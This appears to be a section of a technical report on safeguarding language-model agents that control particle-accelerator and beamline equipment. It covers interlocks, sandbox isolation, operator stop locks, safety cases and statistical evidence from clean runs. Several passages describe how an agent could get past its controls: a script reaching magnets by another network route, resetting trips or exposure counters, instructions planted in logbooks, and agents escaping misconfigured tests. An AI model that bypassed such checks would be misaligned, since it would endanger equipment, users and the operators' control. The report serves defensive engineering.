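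### "It can be undone, so nobody need be asked"

This argument is attractive because accepting it would remove most confirmation prompts. It assumes that somebody will notice the mistake soon, that the mistake will be easy to reverse, and that the harm doesn't build up from one action to the next.

The harm from a mistake includes everything lost before anyone notices it. If an agent moves a beamline mirror slightly out of position, an operator can move it back in five seconds. But if the mistake happens at the start of a night of unattended measurements, it may spoil eight hours of data.

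A rough calculation shows when a prompt is worth the trouble. Suppose one write in a hundred is wrong, answering a prompt takes ten seconds, and operators catch half of the wrong writes. These figures are assumptions, though the last is consistent with experiments on automation bias.

| Mistake | Loss if it goes through | Average saving per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices after a minute and corrects it in another | 2 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
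| The mirror is out of place all night | 8 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| The ALS beam is lost for half an hour on 40 beamlines | 20 beamline-hours | 6 minutes |

The prompt takes more time than it saves in the first case but is clearly worthwhile in the other two. It breaks even when the error would lose about 33 minutes. The mirror is as easy to move back as any motor, so whether a prompt is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how long the error would last.

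The calculation leaves out approval fatigue, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single mistake could destroy a magnet.

Sometimes it takes less effort to detect mistakes sooner. If software takes a reference measurement every 15 minutes during the night and pauses the scan when the result is wrong, the mirror error wastes at most about 15 minutes of data collection, plus the time until someone corrects it. If a person is on hand, that may bring the loss below the break-even point. If the scan stays paused until morning, the night is still largely wasted, but the sample is not exposed for hours to no purpose.

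It also matters who notices a mistake. The agent is poorly placed to notice its own, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also hide it. A visiting user might not recognise a subtle change in the beam, and the people affected may be on another beamline and not know that an agent has changed anything. Notifying everyone who shares the beam would at least tell them where to look for the cause.

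Small steps can add up to permanent damage. Suppose a sample can withstand 60 seconds of X-rays on one spot, and an image takes two seconds. No single image does visible harm, but an agent that keeps adjusting the focus and trying again will use up the sample with the thirtieth image, without proposing an unusual action. Asking a person to approve each image would not help much, because the thirtieth request looks just like the first. The software needs to track the total exposure for each spot, prevent the agent from resetting that total, and stop at a limit set by someone who knows the sample.

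A series of changes can be hard to reverse even when each change is reversible. If the agent raises a corrector's current by 0.5 A ten times, an undo function that stores only the previous value can reverse only 0.5 A of the 5 A change. The software should also store the values from the start of the session.

### Matching the safeguard to the loss

How much protection an action needs depends on how hard it is to undo and how long a problem would take to detect. The following table applies the arguments above as a starting point for a facility's own rules. Nobody has tested it in operation.

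| Cost of reversal | Software detects the error within seconds | A person notices during the shift | Nobody may notice until the data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes at most | Limits and an automatic return to the old value; no prompt | Limits, a notification and one approval for the whole plan | Approval of the plan and regular reference measurements |
| Hours of work or beam time | Limits, approval of each write and a rehearsed recovery | Approval of each write after a simulation or an independent check | Only prewritten procedures that end by measuring the result, approved by qualified staff |
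| Irreversible, harm builds up slowly | An automatic cut-off at a fixed total | The same cut-off, set with a wide margin | The same cut-off, and a trial on a spare sample first |
| Irreversible, harm is sudden | An interlock, or no access for the agent | An interlock, or no access for the agent | An interlock, or no access for the agent |

For the damage in the last row, even an immediate alarm comes too late, and asking a person for approval is too weak a protection on its own. Slow damage also can't be undone, but a limit on the sample's total X-ray exposure can stop it in time. A facility can't forbid exposure altogether, because it is the purpose of the experiment.

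Computer-network operators face a similar problem. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) review research on agents that diagnose and repair networks and cloud services. They propose that each level of autonomy should have its own permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and rollback duties. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. Basing safeguards on how much authority an agent has, as their scheme does, isn't enough at a beamline, because a single permission to move motors can cover both harmless and dangerous moves.

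Staff should therefore assign each channel or procedure to a row without input from the agent. Like a value limit, the assignment may have to change with the state of the machine. Software can read the beam current and apply a stricter row whenever there is a beam. If it cannot get a reading, it should assume there is a beam.

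## Interlocks, isolation and the operator's power to stop the agent

Where a mistake could cause sudden, irreversible harm, the last defence has to work without an operator or a language model. Accelerators have two such defences, both using interlocks that act whether a person or a model sent the last command. Machine protection keeps the beam or a device from destroying equipment. Personnel protection protects people from radiation, for example by cutting off the X-rays if someone opens the door of a shielded room.

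Schmidt's *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) describes machine protection as instruments that monitor the beam and equipment, a way to stop the beam safely, and an interlock system that connects them. Machine protection must handle failures including wrong data from the control system and wrong settings from operators, so engineers were already designing for bad commands before anyone connected a language model to an accelerator.

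### Three turns around the LHC

Each of the two proton beams in CERN's Large Hadron Collider stores 362 megajoules (MJ), about as much energy as 87 kg of TNT. Blocks called collimators catch stray protons at the edge of the beam. CERN treats a sudden loss into them of more than 1 MJ, less than 0.3 per cent of one beam's energy, as critical. When something goes wrong, fast magnets must therefore steer the whole beam out of the ring and into a block that can absorb it.

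*Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (Lindstrom, Bélanger and colleagues, 2020) gives each step's duration in millionths of a second (µs).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The fastest instruments detect the failure | 20 to 80 µs |
| The signal reaches the dump system | up to 100 µs |
| The dump magnets wait for a gap in the beam | up to 89 µs |
| The whole beam leaves the ring | 89 µs |

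Once an instrument has confirmed a failure, both beams are certain to be out of the ring within 278 µs, or about three turns. Confirming the failure can take a few more turns, because the instruments have to rule out electrical noise. CERN therefore requires that no fast failure cause critical losses within ten turns, or about 0.9 ms.

If a language model took three seconds to answer (an assumed figure), the protons would circle the ring about 34,000 times before it did. Schmidt calculates that a power failure in one group of magnets would move the beam by one standard deviation of its width in 0.7 milliseconds. After 10 milliseconds, the beam would have moved by 14 standard deviations, far enough to hit the collimators and destroy them all.

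A wrong command can be worse than a power failure. If the control system reversed the normal voltage on those magnets, their current would at first change twice as fast as in a power failure, according to Schmidt's formula.

Some failures happen too fast for even the beam dump to respond. The magnets that inject and extract the beam act on it in a single pass, so if one misfires, CERN can rely only on absorbers placed where the misdirected beam would strike.

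### Why protection stays separate from control

Ordinary controls keep a plant within its normal range, and protective systems take over when the controls fail. If both depend on the same sensor, computer or power supply, a single fault can create the danger and disable the protection. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, therefore expects protective systems to be independent of the controls. Wherever the two share something, the plant's owner has to consider how one failure could affect both. The LHC also detects the same magnet failure in different ways, by measuring the magnet's current and the particles that escape from the beam.

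HSE uses "interlock" only for a device that blocks a dangerous action, and "trip" for one that shuts equipment down after it has passed a limit. An interlock resets itself once the condition has cleared, but a trip should not reset itself without good reason. A facility should therefore withhold the trip reset command from the agent, which might otherwise treat a trip as one more error to clear before trying again.

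Pandolfi and colleagues state that Lightfall's agent and its tools are "not part of the equipment- or personnel-safety envelope". They rely on device controllers, which have motion limits and hard stops, to prevent damage, and on independent hardware that governs radiation and access to prevent injury. They expect both to block unsafe commands from anyone. In their view, Lightfall's own confirmation prompts and logs reduce mistakes and provide accountability but are not a primary safety mechanism.

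The statement divides duties sensibly, but it doesn't show that the lower layers at a particular beamline are complete. For example, a limit switch stops a motor at the end of its track, but it won't prevent a collision between two devices that are each within range.

Operators also need a stop button that does not depend on the agent's code, even if the agent has written a convenient one. When Lightfall's agent wrote the panel for moving samples between vacuum chambers, it put an emergency stop at the top. The same generated code had connected "LL Z" to the wrong device. If the button stopped only the devices on the panel, it would not have stopped the real LL Z.

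### "Interlocks stop anything dangerous, so the agent can have a free hand"

Two recent papers make similar arguments. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests that a nuclear plant might use AI for many purposes if it confined the AI and based its safety claim on conventional back-up systems. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, wants large facilities to provide hardware interlocks that prevent unsafe movements whatever the agent requests. Facilities could then invest in those interlocks instead of restricting how complex their users' agents may be.

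Bye and Le Houx would both restrict agents. Bye requires the AI to have limited inputs and outputs, and Le Houx requires agents to pass tests in a simulated beamline before they can control the real one. Still, if interlocks stopped everything dangerous, a facility might reasonably ask why it needs the other safeguards.

Interlocks guard against injury and major damage, but an agent can do a great deal of harm without causing either. It can measure at the wrong energy all night, use up a sample or let the beam drift away from a good position. No interlock would trip in these cases, because the equipment remains safe.

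An interlock that works perfectly can also reduce users' beam time. If an agent caused one unnecessary beam loss a week at the ALS, and each interrupted 40 beamlines for half an hour, users would lose 1,040 beamline-hours a year.

Protective equipment can create hazards. Lindstrom and colleagues studied a device that will protect new LHC magnets by spreading heat through their coils. If it triggered by mistake, it would disturb the beam faster than any other known failure, so they present a design change. Even an ordinary beam dump has side effects, because removing one beam also removes the force it exerts on the other.

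### More demands, more accidents

The free-hand argument also overlooks how often the interlocks would have to act. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and they design an interlock for a certain frequency of demands. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, give the basic relation:

accident frequency = demand frequency × probability of failure on demand.

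Suppose an interlock fails on one demand in a thousand and faces one demand every ten years. The expected accident frequency is then 0.0001 a year. If an agent raises the demand rate to one a year, the expected accident frequency rises tenfold to 0.001 a year, even though the interlock hasn't changed.

Under HSE's guidance, a plant may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it treats that system as safety equipment. HSE considers one failure in ten typical for an operator responding to a problem in a well-designed system. If an agent made ten dangerous errors a year, such an operator would stop nine and leave one for the interlock. If operators let half of the errors through, as they might when approving the agent's writes, five would reach the interlock.

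The simple formula is not reliable at five demands a year. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines low-demand operation as no more than one demand a year. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* also requires demands to come no more than twice as often as proof tests, in which staff check the interlock for hidden faults. Lundteigen and colleagues consider this second condition outdated.

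The formula breaks down because an interlock usually fails through a hidden fault, which remains until a test or a demand reveals it. If faults occur *F* times a year and staff test the interlock every *T* years, a fault stays hidden for half that interval on average. The probability of failure on demand is then about *F* × *T*/2. With yearly tests, a probability of 0.001 means 0.002 faults a year, or one in 500 years. Analog Devices' *hazardous event rate* gives a more general formula from an IEC technical report, in which *D* is the number of demands a year:

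accident frequency = *F* × (1 − e^(−*D* × *T*/2)).

The two formulas give these results for the example interlock:

| Demands a year | Simple formula | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 accidents a year | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.0018 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.0020 |

The general formula levels off at 0.002 because each fault can lead to only one accident, provided staff then repair the interlock. There is no sudden change at one demand a year, and Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". In this example, a careless agent could therefore raise the accident frequency about twentyfold, not five-hundredfold as the simple formula suggests.

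However, both formulas assume that a working interlock would stop the hazard. If its designers never considered a combination of settings, it will fail every time that combination occurs, and the number of accidents will keep rising with the number of demands. An agent that tries settings no operator would choose is more likely to find such a gap. The formulas also assume that nobody has weakened the interlock, so the agent must not be able to change its thresholds or switch it off.

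Testing the interlock more often can offset some of the extra demands, but this soon becomes impractical. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a pressure-relief system at a gas plant, where going from two demands a year to 20 raises the number of proof tests from about four a year to 36 for the same tolerable accident frequency. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment.

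A facility should limit how often its interlocks are needed. Software limits help by refusing many bad writes before they can affect the equipment. The facility should also record how often the interlocks act, starting well before it introduces the agent. If they act more often afterwards, staff can reduce the agent's permissions without waiting for an accident.

### Confining the agent's program

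Isolation limits what the agent's program can reach. Hellert describes a language model that writes code as plain text in a closed-off environment with no access to the control system. The scripts then run in a separate restricted environment, behind gateways that divide the network into segments.

For the APS, Du and colleagues recommend running agent-written code under an account without special privileges. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, can hide most of the computer's files from the code. The code may read the experiment's input files but can write only to designated folders. Passwords stay with the services that use them, and the code can connect only to approved services. Limits on memory and computing time prevent a runaway script from slowing other programs on the same computer.

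The agent can't be completely isolated, because it has to reach both the instrument and the language model. Du and colleagues suggest running the agent on a computer in the instrument's private network, with a model the institution provides or one that runs locally. If an outside company hosts the model, the facility needs an opening in its network for requests and replies, and should make sure nothing else can pass through it.

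Lightfall has less separation, since its agent runs inside the same program as the operator's interface. This lets the agent inspect panels and devices directly. But if the agent's code froze the program, the pause and abort buttons could freeze too.

Hellert's four layers of protection (code isolation, human approval, checks on writes and network isolation) are less independent than presented, because a script that finds another network route to the magnets also escapes the limits on writes.

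A facility therefore has to test the boundary as well as configure it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had reached real organisations' systems from misconfigured tests. To look for such openings, a staff member could work from inside the agent's environment and try to:

- write directly to a dummy channel that controls nothing,
- open a file outside the permitted folders,
- connect to an outside website, and
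- reach a neighbouring beamline.

Every attempted write should fail. The same write should succeed from an operator's console, because otherwise the failure could be due to a mistyped channel name and not a working barrier. Staff should repeat these tests whenever they change the agent, its container or the network.

Even perfect isolation won't stop the agent from setting a permitted magnet wrongly.

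### Taking control away from the agent

Du and colleagues want an agent to have exclusive control of equipment while operating it, but they want the operator to be able to override the agent immediately. They propose a shared lock that would record who holds it and which equipment it covers. The lock would expire safely if the holder's program failed, and an operator could revoke it at any time. The APS accelerator already uses similar "run-control" channels, which mark hardware that one process is changing and prevent new automated processes from starting.

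If the agent crashes, its lock should last until the equipment has come to rest, unless an operator takes it over. If the lock expired at once while a stage was still moving, another program could send the stage a conflicting command.

The operator must be able to revoke the lock without the agent's cooperation, because the model may be busy or wrong about the situation. But revocation only blocks new commands, and earlier ones may still be running. Du and colleagues recommend letting long measurements continue in the background so that the agent can keep talking to the user. Several measurements can run at once, each with its own job number.

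The stop command therefore has to go to the service that operates the equipment, which at some APS beamlines is the Queue Server. BAIT MCP's published tools include ones for starting and stopping the queue, but none for aborting a running plan. Before relying on the stop tool, staff should check whether it halts the current plan or only prevents the next one from starting.

### Stopping halfway through a change

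An operator who presses stop wants the equipment to be safe, but freezing everything in place doesn't always make it safe. The right response depends on what the equipment is doing.

| What is happening | Effect of freezing everything | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| A motor is approaching a detector | Prevents the collision | Halt at once |
| X-rays are hitting a sample during a scan | The beam keeps damaging one spot | Close the shutter, then halt the motors |
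| Three of six magnets in an orbit bump have changed | The beam stays off its path | Return all the changed magnets to their old values together |
| A heater is warming a reactor | The reactor stays hot and the reaction continues | Reduce the heat at a safe rate |
| The LHC is raising its beam energy | The beam remains in a machine that nobody fully controls | Dump the beam, then deal with the magnets |

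The LHC takes about 20 minutes to raise its beam energy and then keeps the beams colliding for hours. According to Schmidt, operators extract the beams at the end of this cycle or whenever a failure occurs, so every stage has a defined safe response. Few agent-written scripts define a safe response for every stage.

When staff approve a procedure, they should also choose how to stop it, since an operator has no time to work that out in an emergency. One stop button can then trigger the right sequence, which staff should test halfway through a real ramp. The sequence must not require an answer from the language model. If the sequence fails or takes too long, the interlocks still have to protect the equipment.

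### Handing control back

After a stop, the operator has to take over equipment they may not have touched for hours. Bye doubts that people can be relied on to intervene after only monitoring a system for a long time, and asks whether their skills will last. He raises the "wild idea" of a system that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators active. A safer way to maintain their skills is to have them regularly run the agent's procedures by hand.

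To make the handover easier, the software should also show which channels the agent changed, their old and present values, which jobs are still running and which commands have no confirmed result. It should take this information from the logs and live readings, not from the agent's own account of what it did.

Returning control to the agent is risky too, because the operator may have changed settings in the meantime. The agent should discard its unfinished plan, read the equipment's current state and obtain new approvals.

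### Autonomy levels and the operating envelope

Le Houx proposes a scale for how much of an experiment a system decides for itself. He designed it for large shared facilities, where visitors typically have 48 to 96 hours of beam time and cannot spend days training an agent on the instrument.

| Level | Who or what makes the decisions |
|---|---|
| 0, manual | A person aligns the instrument and takes every measurement |
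| 1, scripted | A script follows fixed instructions, even if the sample fails |
| 2, reflexive | Software adjusts the measurement using simple readings, as in automatic focusing |
| 3, heuristic | Software interprets the data and searches for features the user has specified |
| 4, supervisory | Software plans work across many samples, and a person can veto its decisions |
| 5, autonomous | Software forms hypotheses and tests them without a person |

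He places most of the existing systems he examines at Level 2 and considers Level 5 an unacceptable risk for a shared national facility. The Lightfall scan of May 2026 would probably also fall near Level 2. To choose each position, it used the same kind of statistical model as a system he rates slightly above Level 2.

The scale is useful for describing what a facility is buying or approving, but it doesn't measure danger. A Level 1 script can drive a motor into a detector, while a Level 3 system that controls only the exposure time may be unable to damage the equipment.

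The potential for harm depends more on the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions within which the system may act. Le Houx borrows the idea from self-driving cars, where it is called an operational design domain. A beamline's envelope might specify the types of sample, the range of X-ray energies and how far each motor may move. If conditions move outside the envelope, the system must return control to a person.

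The envelope should also cover speed. Le Houx requires the whole cycle of measuring, deciding and acting to take no more than a tenth of the time in which the sample changes noticeably. In his example, a crack grows by one micrometre a second and the experiment can resolve a tenth of a micrometre. The crack grows that far in 100 milliseconds, so the cycle must take no more than 10 milliseconds. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a common type of fast network takes about 80 milliseconds. By the same rule, an agent that needs three seconds to respond suits only samples that take at least 30 seconds to change noticeably.

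Scientific discovery is hard to confine to a fixed envelope, because researchers often want to explore conditions that nobody understands yet. A strange reading could come from a discovery or a faulty detector, so Le Houx would have the agent check the instrument's calibration before pursuing it. If an experiment could fail in unknown ways, he would keep it at Level 3, with a person confirming the agent's findings.

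His rule of returning control to a person doesn't work when a scan runs overnight with nobody there. An unattended scan needs an automatic fallback that makes the equipment safe and alerts someone. It also needs a named, reachable person with the authority and means to stop it. Lightfall records the logged-in user with every tool call, but that user may be asleep and unable to intervene.

Le Houx says that the facility is liable if an agent attempts an unsafe action and the interlocks fail to reject it. But he also proposes that the user should be liable whenever the facility's simulation had correctly predicted the damage. These two rules conflict if the simulation warned of a collision and the interlock then failed to prevent it.

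A facility should decide who is responsible for each part of safety before the scan begins. The facility could be responsible for the interlocks and the operating envelope, since visitors cannot inspect or repair them. The visiting scientist could be responsible for choosing the sample and describing its hazards accurately, and a named staff member on duty for responding to alarms. If nobody can be on duty to respond to alarms, the scan should run only if its automatic fallback can make the equipment safe without help.

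## What evidence would justify letting the assistant act

Once a facility has assigned responsibilities, someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the agent to start changing settings. Engineers in hazardous industries justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Le Houx wants a rigorous safety case for every autonomous system on a beamline. He argues that if an agent damages unique equipment, liability extends beyond the operator to the process that certified the agent.

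Nobody could write a convincing safety case for letting the agent run the accelerator, because the list of things that could go wrong would be endless. A narrow permission is more manageable. For example, a facility might consider letting the agent adjust twelve specific corrector magnets during machine studies, which are scheduled periods when physicists test the accelerator itself and no users take data.

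### Stating the claim

As worded, the permission would allow a change of 0.01 A or 10 A, with a weak beam or a full one. A safety case needs a claim precise enough for evidence to prove it wrong. With invented numbers, it might read:

*During scheduled machine studies, with at most 5 mA of beam in the ring, the agent may move the currents of twelve named correctors by up to 1 A from their starting values. Its mistakes will not damage equipment and will waste at most one hour of study time a month.*

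The two promises need different evidence. If staff can show that a 5 mA beam is too weak to damage anything it might hit, the promise about equipment holds no matter how often the agent makes mistakes. The promise about study time depends on the agent's error rate, which staff have to measure.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

Staff can find the hazards using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They first list the losses they want to prevent, then the conditions that could lead to those losses, and then the commands that could create those conditions, which are called unsafe control actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the method as treating a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which keeps something below it within bounds. The agent is one controller, and the operator who approves its writes is another.

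For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe:

- **Given when it should not be.** The agent changes a thirteenth magnet, or changes a permitted one while users are taking data.
- **Omitted.** The agent changes the first magnet of an orbit bump but never changes the others that should bring the beam back to its path.
- **Mistimed.** The agent takes the next step before the beam has settled, or while an automatic program is correcting the same magnets.
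- **Held too long or stopped too soon.** The agent leaves a test current in place after the measurement, and the next users receive a misdirected beam.

A check on each write can catch many commands of the first kind, but it will miss an omitted command, which produces no write to check, and a test current that stays on after a valid write. Those hazards need a safeguard that monitors the state of the machine. The table shows how part of the safety case might look.

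| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to another magnet | An EPICS gateway accepts writes to the twelve channels only | On a copy of the gateway, test writes to every other channel fail | Someone may later open another network route |
| The agent writes during user beam | The gateway refuses writes unless the machine is in study mode | Tests in every mode, and with the mode signal missing | Staff may select the wrong mode |
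| Permitted changes add up and steer the beam into the pipe wall | The beam is weak, and an interlock dumps it if it strays too far | Staff steer a weak beam to the threshold and confirm the dump | The beam may stray between two monitors |
| The agent stops halfway through a group of changes | A separate program restores all twelve starting currents | Staff stop the agent at random points in rehearsals | Hysteresis may leave slightly different fields |
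| A test current stays on after the study | Users get no beam until all twelve currents match their saved values | Staff leave one magnet wrong on purpose and try to start user beam | The tolerance may be too loose |

The last column lists the remaining doubts that whoever approves the permission would be accepting. A reviewer from outside the project should try to add to it. If the project team found no doubts, the reviewer should suspect that it did not search thoroughly.

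### When an AI writes the hazard analysis

A language model can produce a list of hazards like this one in minutes. Siddique (2026) warns in *The Competence Shadow* that a list written by AI narrows what analysts look for. They tend to adopt its categories and spend their time checking its entries instead of searching for missing ones. If they think of a hazard the AI left out, they may doubt themselves. Managers who see a first draft produced in minutes may also allow less time for the rest of the analysis.

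Siddique argues that these effects multiply. If each of the four effects left analysts with 80 per cent of their ability to find missing hazards (an invented figure), all four together would leave them with 41 per cent. His paper presents a formal model, not an experiment, and some of its numbers are his own estimates, such as the 60 to 70 per cent of effort that he expects engineers to spend checking the AI's output.

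Other research he cites gives the objection some support. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. An analyst who has corrected half a list may feel that the work is thorough, but correcting entries doesn't reveal the missing ones. For example, a technician might know that one of the twelve correctors was wired backwards, so that a positive step moves the beam the wrong way. A model could include that hazard only if someone had written it down.

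The objection is strongest when the AI produces the first draft. Siddique also models people finishing their own list before asking the AI what is missing. This removes the AI's effects on their categories and attention, although they may still doubt the hazards that only they listed. The experiment in which trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better after recording their own answer also supports this order. The AI can then add hazards to the list with much less risk of hiding any.

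*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four kinds of unsafe command to AI tools that write safety analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report issued with unresolved errors. A facility that uses such a tool should therefore keep a record of the model's version and the exact system description given to it with the safety case.

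### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes *n* writes and none of them is wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a run of good luck is always possible. If the rate is *p* and the writes are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small *p*, that gives

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*,

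because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

In the Maryland tests, Wang and colleagues' filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts, so it probably refuses fewer than about 0.5 per cent of good scripts of that kind. This result doesn't show how often the filter approves dangerous scripts, because a filter that approved everything would have passed the same test. To bound that rate, staff have to submit dangerous scripts and count the approvals.

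The number of error-free writes a facility needs to see depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the agent makes 200 writes a week during machine studies, each bad write wastes half an hour, and the facility can tolerate one wasted hour a month. The agent could then make two bad writes in about 870, or about one in 430.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean writes needed | Time at 200 writes a week |
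|---|---|---|
| 1 in 430 | 1,300 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Nearly 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | Nearly 290 years |

Bye writes that nuclear process control requires a failure rate of around one in a million, whereas AI engineers might be content with 94 per cent correct answers. No facility could demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure rate by watching an agent work. This is a strong reason to base any claim about serious damage on the beam current and the interlock, and to use the agent's record only for claims about wasted time.

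Even a good agent can fail a long test. An agent with a true error rate of one in 100,000 writes has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 30,000 writes. After one error, the facility would need about 47,000 writes in total, with no further errors, to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. It should not dismiss the error as a fluke and restart the count, because enough restarts will eventually produce a clean run.

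The 3/*n* rule also assumes that writes are independent, but those within a scan are not. If the agent picks the wrong magnet at the start of a scan with 600 writes, all 600 go to the wrong place. Fifty clean scans contain 30,000 writes but only 50 choices of magnet, so they rule out only a rate of wrong choices above about 6 per cent.

The writes used as evidence must resemble the ones the agent will make later. Thirty thousand repetitions of a familiar sweep reveal little about how it will handle an unusual study. Staff must also be able to recognise bad writes. If they notice only half, 30,000 apparently clean writes rule out error rates above one in 5,000, rather than above one in 10,000.

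Staff can gather some of the evidence faster without using the accelerator. They could connect the agent to a software copy of the control system, give it 3,000 past requests from operators, and count how often it picks the wrong channel. If it never does, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such requests is below about one in 1,000. Requests invented by staff would be weaker evidence, because people writing a test tend to be clearer than busy operators.

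Ordinary rule-based software needs far fewer tests because it gives the same answer under the same conditions. For twelve magnets, 48 tests are enough to try a value just above each maximum, a value just below each minimum, and steps that are too large in either direction. A few more should check what happens when the limits database is missing or the checking code crashes.

### Safeguards that fail together

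Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose the limits check misses 10 per cent of wrong writes, the simulation misses 10 per cent and the operator misses 50 per cent. If these failures were independent, 0.5 per cent of wrong writes would get past all three. If one write in a hundred is wrong, one write in 20,000 would then be wrong and reach a magnet.

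Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates is valid only if each safeguard is as likely to catch the mistakes that the others miss as it is to catch any other mistake. Suppose someone has mistyped a limit for one of the twelve magnets in the table that both the limits check and the simulation use. Neither can now catch a wrong write to that magnet. If the agent's mistakes are spread evenly across the twelve magnets, the operator is the only safeguard against a twelfth of them, and misses half of those. The share of mistakes that get through rises roughly ninefold, from 0.5 to about 4.6 per cent, even though the other eleven magnets are as well protected as before. About one write in 2,200 is then wrong and reaches a magnet.

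The real figure could be even higher, because the operator's prompt may take its limits from the same table and show the wrong value as normal. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers also caught fewer of the automated reviewer's misses than they would have if the two had failed independently.

Wang and colleagues leave the limits entirely to the operator's configuration, including limits on combinations, such as the total optical power of several channels that feed one laser beam. The filter cannot detect when such a limit is missing or wrong, so its good test results apply only if the configuration is correct.

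Staff can look for shared causes by tracing where each safeguard gets its information. The same channel database may supply the name for the agent's write, the operator's prompt, the log and the rollback. If that name is wrong, all four will contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it. A facility could have a second person compile the simulation's limits from the manufacturers' ratings, then compare that table with the existing limits table. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking high-consequence actions against independent measurements that the agent does not control. For the correctors, beam monitors wired directly to the interlock would meet this recommendation, since they respond to the beam's actual position and use neither the limits table nor the channel database.

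Tracing will not find everything. Bye asks whether AI will bring common causes of failure that nobody has thought of yet. A safety case should therefore not claim a very small combined failure rate merely because the system has many layers of safeguards.

### Replacing the model

A new language model may choose different channels, interpret vague requests differently or respond to a refusal in a new way, so the old model's clean record is only weak evidence about the new one. At 200 writes a week, a facility needs nearly three years to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000. The products behind these agents can change within weeks, so a facility that keeps up with new models will never finish collecting that evidence.

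Evidence for safeguards outside the model stays valid much longer. The gateway still blocks the thirteenth magnet, and the interlock still dumps a stray beam, whichever model sent the command. This is true only if the new model cannot alter these safeguards and no new tool lets it bypass them. Staff should still repeat the isolation tests after a change, because a more capable model may find a route that the old one never tried.

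| What staff tested | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Choice of channel, units and sign | Test again |
| Behaviour after a refusal or an error message | Test again |
| Resistance to instructions planted in logbooks | Test again |
| Operators' ability to spot wrong proposals | Test again, because the new mistakes may be harder to see |
| An automated reviewer that uses a language model | Test again if its own model changes, and also against the new agent's mistakes |
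| Gateway, limits check and interlock | Keep the evidence and repeat a short check |

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for choosing tests at each stage of a language model's life, including repeated qualification and checks for drift once the model is in use. They suggest that a minor update to a well-established model may need only a limited set of tests. This is reasonable for tests that take up operators' time. But an update labelled minor may still change the model's behaviour substantially, and automated tests take little effort to repeat, so a facility could run all of those after every update.

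A facility needs to know when the model has changed. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want facilities to version, evaluate and retire models as they would instruments, and not let them be "swapped silently beneath a running workflow". Du and colleagues suggest that an agent might be designed to switch to a local model when its usual one is unreachable, but only if the user can see the switch or a person approves it. For an agent that can move magnets, it seems better to require a person's approval, given only if the backup model has passed the same tests.

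*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual abilities as a hazard in itself. It would require the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. In the corrector example, the gateway could store the model version named in the safety case and make the agent read-only whenever a different version is running.

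A company may also alter a hosted model without renaming it. To detect this, staff could give the agent the same 200 requests every morning. If its error rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent, they would see about ten errors instead of two. They would almost certainly miss a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A model that runs on the facility's own computers stays the same until staff replace it, though it may be less capable than the newest hosted models.

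### Logs and near misses

A facility can count the agent's errors only if its logs contain enough detail. Du and colleagues recommend recording the logged-in user, the tool, its arguments, the result, the state of the equipment lock and any operator override. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would record the whole run, including the plan, the versions of the model and data, the text and sources the model received, and the human approvals. For the twelve correctors, the log should also contain the current before and after each write, what the prompt displayed and how long the operator took to answer. Without the prompt and the response time, staff investigating a bad write could not tell whether the operator had a fair chance of noticing it.

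The agent must not be able to edit the record of its actions. Wang and colleagues use a log to which the software can only add entries, and they report that nobody can forge or erase an entry. The log covers every call and every authorisation decision, so staff can reconstruct what the agent did.

Near misses, which are mistakes that a safeguard or a person stopped before they did harm, deserve as much attention as accidents. One refused request for 10.2 A hardly matters, but forty in a month would suggest that the agent often misreads the present current. Near misses are also far more common than accidents, so they give an earlier warning that something has changed.

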